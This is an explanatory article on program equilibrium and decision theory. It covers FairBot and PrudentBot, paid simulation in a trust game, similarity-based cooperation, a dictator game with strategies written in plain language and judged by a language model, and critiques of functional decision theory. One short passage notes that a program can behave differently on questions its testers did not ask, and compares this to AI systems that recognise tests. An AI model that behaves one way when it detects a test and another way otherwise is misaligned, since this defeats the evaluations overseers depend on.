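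The same question arises for PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their results would hold for programs with suitable limits. Duclaux and colleagues show that if every search has the same limit, PrudentBot still exploits a program that always cooperates. But it cooperates with FairBot, or with another PrudentBot, only if the proof that the opponent's search fails is short enough, and nobody knows whether it is.

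### Proof compared with simulation

Proof-based and simulation-based programs can both cooperate with opponents whose code differs from their own. Simulation requires less of the opponent's code, since a program can run tangled code without analysing it. FairBot defects against a program written to cooperate if it cannot prove within its limit that the program will do so. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it rewards programmers for writing code that others can analyse. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that always defects, so it avoids the ε-grounded FairBot's trade-off between losses to such programs and running time.

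Two FairBots need to find only one proof, as Filan pointed out to Oesterheld, but finding it can take far longer than running the simulations. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^17 texts of ten characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs don't have to search in alphabetical order. If they check a known proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut works best when programmers follow a common standard, because the details of the proof depend on the code.

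Löb's theorem also explains why FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot certainly does too. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot will, and Oesterheld used the theorem to show that such a proof exists.

The original PrudentBot defects against an ε-grounded FairBot because that FairBot sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. Oesterheld's variant requires only a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least *t*. It cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if *t* is at most 1 − *e*, where *e* is the chance that the FairBot cooperates outright. If *e* is 1%, *t* can be as high as 99%.

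Barasz and colleagues concluded that their theorems show that such cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. Real agents rarely have each other's complete code, and Oesterheld wondered in the interview how many practical programs anyone can prove things about. He and Filan treat the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs. Critch and colleagues argue that the same reasoning could apply to any agent that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and can reason about those derivations and the resources they require.

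One of their programs cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two such programs both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 80% of the time if *q* is 90%. Each program still needs a proof about the probability, even though it doesn't need to be certain that its opponent will cooperate. An agent who relies on a belief that may be mistaken can be exploited. If she is right with probability *p* that her opponent will cooperate, she gets 3*p* on average by cooperating. She gets 1 by defecting if any opponent who would have cooperated would foresee her defection and defect too. In that case, cooperating is still better when *p* is above one third.

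Governments and companies can inspect each other's rules and reason about them, though they cannot run copies of each other. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that examine each other's policies and staff and then sign a joint statement. In it, they declare that each will cooperate once convinced that the other will, that the attached records show this, and that both will therefore cooperate. The statement is not a contract and adds no penalties, so it works only if the institutions really have such policies and their inspectors can tell.

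Large neural networks have the opposite problem, since they are easy to run but hard to prove anything about. Duclaux and colleagues, who also study programs with only partial information about each other, expect research on the internal workings of these networks to help other agents reason about what the networks will do.

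## When prediction is costly, one-sided or incomplete

The programs in the last two sections could read each other's complete code for free. Agents often know much less about each other. Checking what another agent will do may cost money, and sometimes only one side can do it. The check may also reveal only the odds of each action, or roughly how similar the two agents are.

### Paying to simulate a partner

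Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In a version of their main example, an investor can hand money to a partner or walk away. If she invests and he is honest, each gains 10. If she invests and he steals, he gains 50 and she loses 50. If she walks away, both get 0. She can pay 1 to simulate him before deciding, and he cannot base his choice on whether she does.

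Without simulation, the partner would steal from anyone who invested, so the investor doesn't invest. Her option to simulate him for a fee can make trade possible, but he still won't always be honest. If he were, she would save the fee and invest without simulating him, and he would then do better by stealing. In any equilibrium with trade, both therefore randomise, she over whether to simulate and he over whether to steal.

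Let *t* be the probability that he steals. After simulating him, she invests only if he is going to be honest, so her expected payoffs are:

Invest without looking: 10(1 − *t*) − 50*t*

Simulate first: 10(1 − *t*) − 1

These are equal when 50*t* = 1, so *t* is 2% and each option is worth 8.8 to her. Let *s* be the probability that she simulates. He gets 10 if he is honest, whether or not she simulates. If he steals, he gets 50 when she hasn't simulated and nothing when she has, which averages 50(1 − *s*). He is indifferent when *s* is 80%.

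In this equilibrium the investor gets 8.8 and the partner gets 10, compared with 0 each if they don't trade. The partner plans to steal 2% of the time, and the investor catches him in 80% of those cases, so he robs her 0.4% of the time.

The equilibrium without trade also remains. If she expects him to steal more than 90% of the time, even simulating him is not worth the fee, so she does not trade. He then loses nothing by planning to steal.

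One might expect her to simulate more often as the fee falls. The table shows the equilibrium with trade at different fees, where one exists.

| Fee | Partner steals | Investor simulates | Investor's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 80% | 9.88 | 10 |
| 1 | 2% | 80% | 8.80 | 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 80% | 4.00 | 10 |
| 9 | No trade | Never | 0 | 0 |

The investor has to simulate at the rate that keeps the partner indifferent between honesty and theft. The fee doesn't affect the partner's payoffs, so lowering it doesn't change that rate, but it does make the partner more honest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in every game of this kind. Except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium jumps, the simulator's strategy stays the same as the fee changes, and the other player's strategy changes linearly.

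They also point out that Parfit's hitchhiker resembles this trust game, with the driver as the investor. But the driver always predicts, while the investor has to decide whether prediction is worth the price. If the partner is an FDT agent, the output of her decision function affects the investor only when the investor predicts. When the investor predicts 80% of the time, the outputs "be honest" and "steal" are both worth 10 to her, so FDT gives her no reason to be honest every time.

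### When simulation helps and when it harms

The trust game belongs to a class of games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could visibly commit to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every original one, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Their result excludes games where the simulator has equally good replies that affect the other player differently.

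In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. For example, if one player wins by guessing the other's number, the guesser would like to simulate the other player, who would like to make that as difficult as possible.

More surprisingly, the ability to simulate for free can hurt the simulator, even though she doesn't have to use it. Suppose Row can simulate Column in this game:

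| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going left is better for Column whatever Row does, so without simulation Row goes down and gets 2, while Column gets 1. But if Column expects Row to simulate him, her simulation lets him commit to going right. Her best reply is then to go up, which gives him 2 and her 1.

The game of Chicken works the same way. If someone paid one driver to simulate the other, she would always do it, and he could safely drive straight because she would foresee this and swerve. Agents in a commitment race avoid predicting each other because of this danger.

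Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, one person invites another to join a business that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password, one of 456,976 possibilities. A wrong guess would send the first person to prison, so without simulation she leaves the account alone and both profit. If she could easily simulate him, she could learn which password he would choose and take the money. He foresees this and refuses to join, so both would prefer simulation to be too difficult to be worth using.

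In some games, both players do best when simulation takes an intermediate amount of resources. These games are unfair to the simulator if she never simulates the other player, and unfair to the other player if she always does. If either can refuse to play, they cooperate only when she simulates sometimes but not always.

No simple rule covers all these cases. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players is computationally hard in general. The problem is much easier if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly and the payoffs contain no ties or similar coincidences. An algorithm can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. All of this assumes that the simulator has the program her partner will actually run. A dishonest partner could hand over fake code, or change the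 code after the simulator has inspected it.

### Learning only the odds

So far, the simulator has learned exactly what the partner will do, including the result of any random choice he makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The partner now submits a program that may use a source of randomness nobody can predict. By simulating the program, the investor learns how likely it is to steal, but not whether it will steal this time.

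In the trust game, this is enough to destroy cooperation. Suppose the partner is about to submit a program that is always honest. An investor who simulated his program would still invest if it were honest only 99% of the time, so he can keep making it less honest until she is only just willing to invest. If the program is honest with probability *h*, investing is worth 10*h* − 50(1 − *h*) to her, which is positive when *h* is above 50/60, or 83.3%. A program that is always honest earns him 10 from an investor, while one that is honest 83.3% of the time earns him about 16.7.

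The investor would need a program to be honest at least 85% of the time to recover her fee of 1. But she has already spent the fee when she decides whether to invest, so the other player can choose a program that is honest only 83.3% of the time. At that rate she gains nothing on average by investing, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation. Without it, she can only invest blindly or walk away, as in the original game, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

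Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the simulated player can see the simulator's move before replying, then learning the odds never adds an equilibrium that is better for both. The simulated player can always adjust his odds until the simulator gets no more than her guaranteed minimum, and at that point she stops paying to look. (The proof assumes that he never chooses a reply that is worse for both players than some other reply.)

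The result depends on Kovařík and colleagues' assumption that the investor, once she has looked, accepts any program that is worth accepting at that moment. If the partner could foresee that she would reject every program less than 95% honest, he would do better to submit one that met her standard. But she would need a way to make that policy believable, because rejecting a program that is 90% honest would mean giving up an expected gain of 4.

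A smaller change to the game also restores cooperation. Suppose the investor can partially trust the partner, for example by keeping her money somewhere more secure but with higher taxes. The partner's program cannot detect how much she trusts it.

| | Partner is honest | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 10, 10 | −50, 50 |
| Partial trust | 5, 5 | −12.5, 12.5 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

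If the partner is honest too rarely, the investor now switches to partial trust, which is worse for him. She prefers full trust when 10*h* − 50(1 − *h*) is more than 5*h* − 12.5(1 − *h*), which means that *h* is above 37.5/42.5, or about 88.2%. He therefore lowers *h* no further than that, and her investment is worth about 2.9 on average, which she can put toward the fee.

Both players still randomise in equilibrium. The partner usually submits the program that is 88.2% honest, but sometimes one that always steals. The investor either simulates or gives partial trust without simulating. Simulation costs her 1 and saves her 12.5 when she meets the program that always steals, so she is indifferent between her two options if he submits that program 8% of the time. He is indifferent between his two programs if she simulates about 31% of the time. She then gets about 1.7 and he about 8.6. Both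 do better than with no trade, but she would get 8.8 if she could foresee his actual choice.

Learning the odds can also help when the players have to choose the same project before trust becomes an issue. The investor will pay to find out which project the partner's program has chosen, even if the partner has reduced his honesty as far as he can.

Kovařík and colleagues show that a simulator can do better by learning less when the simulated player needs privacy. If the partner in the password example lets a program choose the password, a simulator who learns only that every password is equally likely cannot rob him, so the partner can safely join the business.

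### Cooperating with similar agents

An agent that cannot simulate another may still know how similar they are. For example, two programs might share a code base, or a mediator might compare them and report the result. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* examines how much cooperation two players can sustain when each player's policy receives only a single number measuring how different the two policies are.

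In the simplest case, each player submits a threshold for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Her policy cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below her threshold, and otherwise defects. Each policy observes the gap between the two thresholds plus its own separate noise, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For example, if Row's threshold is 0.5 and Column's is 0.75, the gap is 0.25. Row's policy cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and Column's cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

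If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers hers by a small amount *x*. The gap grows from 0 to *x*, so the probability that Column's policy cooperates falls by *x*. The probability that Row's policy cooperates falls by 2*x*, because the gap is larger and her threshold is stricter. Defecting is worth 1 to Row and Column's cooperation is worth 3, so she gains 2*x* and loses 3*x*, a net loss of *x*.

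| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Raising her threshold above Column's would not help her either, because the gap would make Column's policy cooperate less often, while her own would cooperate as often as before.

The same argument works for any pair of equal thresholds above 0 and up to the maximum noise, if cooperation gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. For instance, two thresholds of 0.4 are in equilibrium, and each policy then cooperates 40% of the time. Thresholds of 0 or below lead to mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium. Wider noise doesn't by itself reduce cooperation, because the players can raise their thresholds in proportion. The shape of the noise does matter. If it follows a bell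 curve and cooperation gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the policies never cooperate more than half the time in equilibrium.

As in other program games, even a CDT agent has a reason to cooperate, because her threshold affects the number that her opponent's policy observes. Small differences between the agents reduce cooperation only slightly here. The program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself also relies on similarity, but it defects if the other program's code has even a single extra space.

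If the designer can choose any measure of similarity, the players can sustain every outcome that gives each of them at least her guaranteed minimum, including very unequal ones, which would bring back the bargaining problem of ordinary program games. But the paper proves that reasonable measures avoid this problem in symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure has to treat the players alike and rate copies as the most similar, and a large difference must reveal little about the policy that produced it. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for both. The result does not hold for every symmetric game. If players who cooperated also had to play Chicken, similarity could get them to cooperate without settling who should swerve.

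An experiment also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. It used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two mathematical functions, each with ten inputs and three outputs, replaced the two actions. The closer a network's output came to one function, the more it was cooperating, and the closer it came to the other, the more it was defecting. Each player got −1 under full cooperation and −5 under full defection. The networks took turns training to do as well as they could against each other.

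Without pretraining, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. A network gains from cooperating with similar opponents only if they do the same, and a randomly initialised network doesn't. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Each network learned to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. In 26 of these runs, the networks still partly cooperated at the end. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, so the networks achieved slightly more than half of the possible gain from cooperation. The two players' payoffs usually differed by very little.

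The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, but less once they trained against each other. The preparation also taught them to distinguish copies from random networks. A trained opponent that will defect is neither a copy nor a random network, and may be much harder to recognise.

### Changes that the other side cannot detect

A single number is enough to support cooperation because it changes when a player lowers her threshold. Duclaux and colleagues study the case where a player can change her behaviour without changing anything her opponent observes. In their model, each program receives a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's code.

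A player has *undetectable deviations* if she can replace any program she might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action she likes, whatever information the program receives about the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. For example, if two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can substitute a program that looks the same but defects. Column's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and Row gets 4 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, however much other information the programs receive about each other.

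Testing a program from the outside can leave this gap. If the opponent has seen only the program's responses to certain test questions, the program's owner can make it behave differently on any other question. As with the repeated tests of an AI system, tests can deter the owner only if the program cannot recognise them.

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how cooperation depends on the amount of information programs have about their opponents. They used eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The payoffs were those of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 subtracted from each. They defined *transparency* as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes, so 0% reveals nothing and 100% identifies the opponent. They also gave every program a level of *caution*. A program with 80% caution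 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent it would cooperate with at 100% transparency.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When caution was 80% and the information was about the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection, but at 48% there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation at 48%.

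| Caution | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

More cautious programs needed more transparency when caution was 50% or higher. Below the threshold, populations nearly always settled on mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with information about behaviour, in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where populations kept cycling.

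The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs were available. They also depend on how long it takes to prove that a search fails, which is an open question and determines the outcome of two of the pairings. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

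### Strategies written in plain language

People and organisations with no code to publish can still describe how they make decisions. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests whether such descriptions can support cooperation. In each round, one player (the dictator) either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all, and the recipient has no say. Every player has already written a strategy in ordinary English, and the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

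Glass wrote nine strategies and had each play the dictator once against every strategy, including itself, for 81 rounds. A player who receives *v* units scores ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who takes everything scores 4.11, while an equal split gives each player 3.43. Splitting equally therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

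| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with Mirror | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who are not too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Anyone who follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
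| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

Selfish took everything in all nine of its rounds as dictator, but only Generous shared with it. Mirror shared with every strategy except Selfish, and those strategies all shared with it. Only the six strategies below the top three, including Generous and Selfish, were *weakly dominated*, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

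Two of those three, the Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, punish each other. The coalition takes from Generous because unconditional sharing supports Selfish. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so it and the coalition take from each other. The coalition's harshness made almost no difference to its overall score. It gained 3.38 by taking from five strategies that Mirror shared with, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry would not share with it.

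Glass also modelled a population in which successful strategies spread, and started it from 2,000 random mixtures. In 79.6% of cases, Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended with a third of the population, and Generous almost disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected Generous, while the coalition almost disappeared. In both outcomes, nearly everyone shared. Cooperation collapsed only when Glass changed the scores so that an equal split was worth less than half as much as taking everything.

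A population in which everyone is Selfish is still a Nash equilibrium, because no single player gains by switching. Glass argues that an author who gives even a small probability to every strategy in the pool would never choose Selfish, because the coalition would do better on average.

Language models seem to interpret these texts consistently. When Glass repeated the 81 decisions with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original on 97.5% of them and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%. But models can agree even when the text doesn't determine the decision. Mirror shares with another copy of Mirror if the copy would share with it, so the text allows both copies to share or both to take. FairBot avoids a similar circularity through Löb's theorem. For Mirror, the language model chose to share, but a different judge could follow the same text and choose to take.

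Glass thinks the game rewards functional rather than causal reasoning. In any single round, taking would gain the dictator 0.68 without causing the recipient to do anything, yet the strategies that always take do worst. But a CDT agent would also publish a conditional strategy, as in other program games.

FDT makes more difference to authors who want to maximise everyone's total score. If they all reason alike, each can treat her choice as the whole group's. Glass calculated how the rest of the population would respond to each choice the group could make. The best choices were the coalition, Chivalry and Mirror, while Generous came eighth out of nine because the self-interested authors could exploit it.

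The language model applied each strategy exactly as written, so no player could publish Mirror and then act like Selfish. A person or organisation can usually publish one set of principles and act on another. If nobody can detect the difference, the published principles give others no reason to cooperate.

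## The objection that functional decision theory is not fully defined

An agent using FDT's formula has to know what else would be different if her decision function returned a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares provide a graph with this information for each problem they discuss, but critics object that nobody has explained how to draw the graph in general. Some also doubt that there is a correct way to draw it. If the critics are right, FDT gives no definite advice on how to deal with many predictors, including some in versions of Newcomb's problem.

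### Supposing what is logically impossible

If a function returns "one box" for some input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. An agent who asks what would follow if it returned "two boxes" is therefore relying on a counterpossible, a conditional whose premise is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had already discussed a graph-based approach and one based on searching for proofs in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

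Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false". In 2017 nobody had proved or refuted that conjecture, so the claim could well have been a contradiction. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, working out how a predictor's forecast would change if her own function returned something else. People often do this without a theory when they notice someone anticipating their actions.

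The comparison suits an agent who is still deliberating and doesn't yet know what her function returns, but it is less helpful once she knows. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that when mathematicians suppose something they know to be false, they do it to derive a contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result would have to be a prime larger than the largest. If FDT agents reasoned this way, anything would follow from a false claim about their function. For example, an agent whose function returns "one box" could conclude that if it returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000.

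One of the proof-searching programs described earlier has this problem. It can defect even against a program that always cooperates, because its own defection makes the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" true.

Schwarz has two further worries. When the agent supposes that her function returns something other than its actual output, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. But arithmetic entails that the function does not return that other output, so her probabilities no longer obey the usual rules. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed when she supposes this. If she imagines FDT giving different advice about blackmail, and its advice about voting would then change too, she might pay or refuse the blackmailer because of what would happen in elections.

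The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that the imagined world would contain any boxes. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value.

### Whether CDT has the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents imagine impossible things too. In a deterministic world an agent can take only one action, yet a CDT agent compares several. If the predictor is perfect, she also imagines it making a mistake, because she imagines changing her act while holding the forecast fixed. They conclude that any principled objection to an agent "controlling" her function's output applies equally to her controlling her act.

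Schwarz denies this. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that her decision function returned "one box" as well. In a deterministic world this would require a different past or a small violation of the laws of nature, but neither is a contradiction. The predictor's mistake isn't a contradiction either, since even a simulation that has never failed could malfunction. CDT may still give bad advice, but it doesn't require anyone to suppose that arithmetic is different.

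FDT may also be able to avoid such suppositions. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that it needs them only on one reading of "my decision algorithm". If the winning lottery number is 7, the winning number could have been even, although 7 itself could not. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can mean the particular function the agent actually uses, or whichever function she uses in the situation under discussion. On the second reading, she asks what would happen if she used an algorithm that returned "two boxes", which is possible. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks this reading is enough for FDT to give its intended advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

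If the agent is certain which function she uses and keeps that fixed, she must again suppose something impossible. Few people know this about themselves, though Kocurek allows that years of therapy or brain scans might reveal it. An AI system that can read its own source code may well know it, and such systems were the original reason for developing FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, that the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor forecasts the function she actually uses. That objection seems weak if the predictor has examined her, since he would have examined a different algorithm and made a different forecast. It is stronger in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two people reason alike by coincidence. If one had used a different algorithm, the other would probably still have used the old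 one, so supposing a different algorithm removes the FDT agent's reason to cooperate.

For agents who do know their own algorithm, Kocurek describes several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some rank impossible worlds by their similarity to the real one, and others extend causal graphs to mathematical facts. He develops a third approach, which treats the supposition as a change in the meaning of the agent's words. When she supposes a contradiction, her "not" works differently, but a theorist describing her still uses the ordinary "not" and the ordinary rules of probability. This answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities but doesn't settle which changes of meaning are reasonable. Kocurek says that this depends on context and that his theory is incomplete.

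### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

An FDT agent also has to know where else her function is running, and MacAskill argues that there is no objective answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, but the same function if people in that country write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it. Nothing inside either machine determines which interpretation is correct.

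A simulation of an agent is also a physical process. MacAskill concludes that whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret its output. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

But both displays depend on the same sum however anyone reads them, and both would change if the sum were different. Subjunctive dependence requires a shared function, not matching symbols. Suppose a predictor's simulation prints 0 when the simulated agent takes one box, and a machine fills the real box whenever it reads 0. The machine will fill the box even if an onlooker thinks that 0 means "two boxes".

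*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay, repeats the calculator argument. A commenter replied that the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and cited the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. Roughly, Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation if its parts are causally organised to go through the corresponding steps for every input it might receive, not just the one it does.

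MacAskill anticipated this kind of answer and objects that, on almost all such accounts, one physical system runs very many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, an agent choosing between boxes would have to imagine a different economy for each option. On Chalmers's account this coincidence is extremely unlikely, because the economy would have to match the algorithm on every possible input. But an account this strict also excludes predictors that FDT's defenders want to include, such as notes on paper and Death's appointment book, because they do not go through the agent's reasoning step by step. A theory of computation can therefore identify copies and faithful simulations, but cruder forecasts must depend on the agent's function in some other way.

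The essay adds a puzzle in which whether two players run the same algorithm seems to depend on what they choose. An agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until now, and the other player defects. It seems she should defect too. But if she does, they have acted alike and apparently run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she should have defected. A defender of FDT can reply that one choice doesn't determine which function someone computes. Two deterministic copies in identical situations cannot choose differently. If the players are not exact copies, the agent needs to know how closely their functions are related.

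### Agents who are similar but not identical

*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, and that no full account exists. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether a change in one agent's algorithm would also change the algorithm of a brother, a near-copy, or the next version of the same AI model. These agents compute different functions, so the rule that exact copies always match does not apply to them. A predictor's model of an agent is rarely an exact copy either, and the essay concludes that FDT gives no advice, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the model is exact.

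A natural repair is to replace the logical "if" with ordinary probability. The agent asks how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returned "one box", and how much if she learned that it returned "two boxes". This is as easy with a rough predictor as with a perfect one. But the essay argues that this repair turns FDT into *updateless EDT*, which chooses the output that would have been the best news before the agent observed anything.

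Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor only checks for the gene. If an agent learned that her algorithm returns "one box", she would be more confident that she lacks the gene and that the opaque box is full. The repaired theory therefore recommends taking one box, even though her choice doesn't affect the gene and FDT is supposed to recommend taking both. It also recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as evidence against EDT.

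The agent could count only what she would learn from her decision about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it is not an algorithm. The essay answers with a version of the case in which a program checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision is now evidence about an algorithm's output, so under the restricted rule she should again not smoke, even though smoking still does no harm.

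Some functional decision theorists might accept the probabilistic version. Yudkowsky and Soares mention colleagues who hope to define an evidential form of FDT, which would condition on the function's output. They lacked a definition of probability conditional on a false logical statement. The table compares FDT's intended advice with the advice of simple updateless EDT, without the refinements that some evidential theorists use to recommend smoking.

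| Problem | FDT as intended | Updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a simulation | Take one box | Take one box |
| Transparent boxes | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | Refuse | Refuse |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke |
| Newcomb's problem with a gene test | Take both boxes | Take one box |

In XOR Blackmail, an updateless EDT agent refuses to pay for the same reason that an ordinary EDT agent would commit, before any letter came, to refusing. The advice that deters blackmailers is therefore the same in both versions, but they differ in how they treat correlations that do not come from someone predicting the agent's reasoning.

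### Predictors that sort people into groups

MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would neither run the agent's algorithm nor represent it. For example, a predictor might only ask where people come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or she might know how the agent has chosen before. On the most natural interpretation, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. But people who favour one-boxing usually do so without asking how the predictor works, and their intuition was part of the motivation for FDT. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that a defender can accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its appeal. He says that without an account of subjunctive dependence, the theory is a "promissory note".

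*Cheating Death in Damascus* is not entirely clear about such cases. It claims in one passage that any reliable predictor's forecast depends on the agent's algorithm, whatever method the predictor uses. In another, it describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, and whose forecast does not depend on the algorithm. The passages are consistent if "reliable" means that the predictor would have been right whichever output the agent's function returned. But to find out whether a predictor is reliable in this sense, an FDT agent has to evaluate the disputed conditional.

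In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal shows that a predictor of this sort could exist today. In one of his examples, 80% of participants belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor predicts that everyone in the smaller group and a random 13.9% of the larger group will take one box. She is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking two.

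To collect the data, the predictor would first have to use some deception to convince other people that they were facing an accurate predictor. A participant must also not know both her group and how often the predictor forecast one-boxing for it. If she did, she could work out the chance that the box was full, and she would learn nothing more from her choice.

Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational here. Upbringing, education or the books that people in a town read might influence both the participant's choice and the earlier choices that the predictor studied. Whichever of these explains the correlation, the participant gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

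He supports this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Two-boxers then always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Yet a participant who considers herself typical will treat her own choice as evidence of the majority's, so EDT recommends one box. FDT's recommendation depends on how many people in the population compute the same function as she does. She should take one box if most of them do, and both if hardly any do. The lack of a theory of similarity therefore matters even when nobody predicts her individual choice.

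Neal also thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, in which case CDT can recommend taking one box too, as explained earlier. If he is right, CDT and FDT largely agree about crude statistical predictors and faithful simulations. They differ about predictors in between, such as someone who reasons about the agent without reproducing her thoughts, and it is hardest to say what FDT recommends in those cases.

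### Small changes that reverse the advice

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose some physical process makes people likely to take one box and leads to money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent observes the process and puts the money there. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to switch to recommending one box, though it seems arbitrary that an agent's involvement should matter so much.

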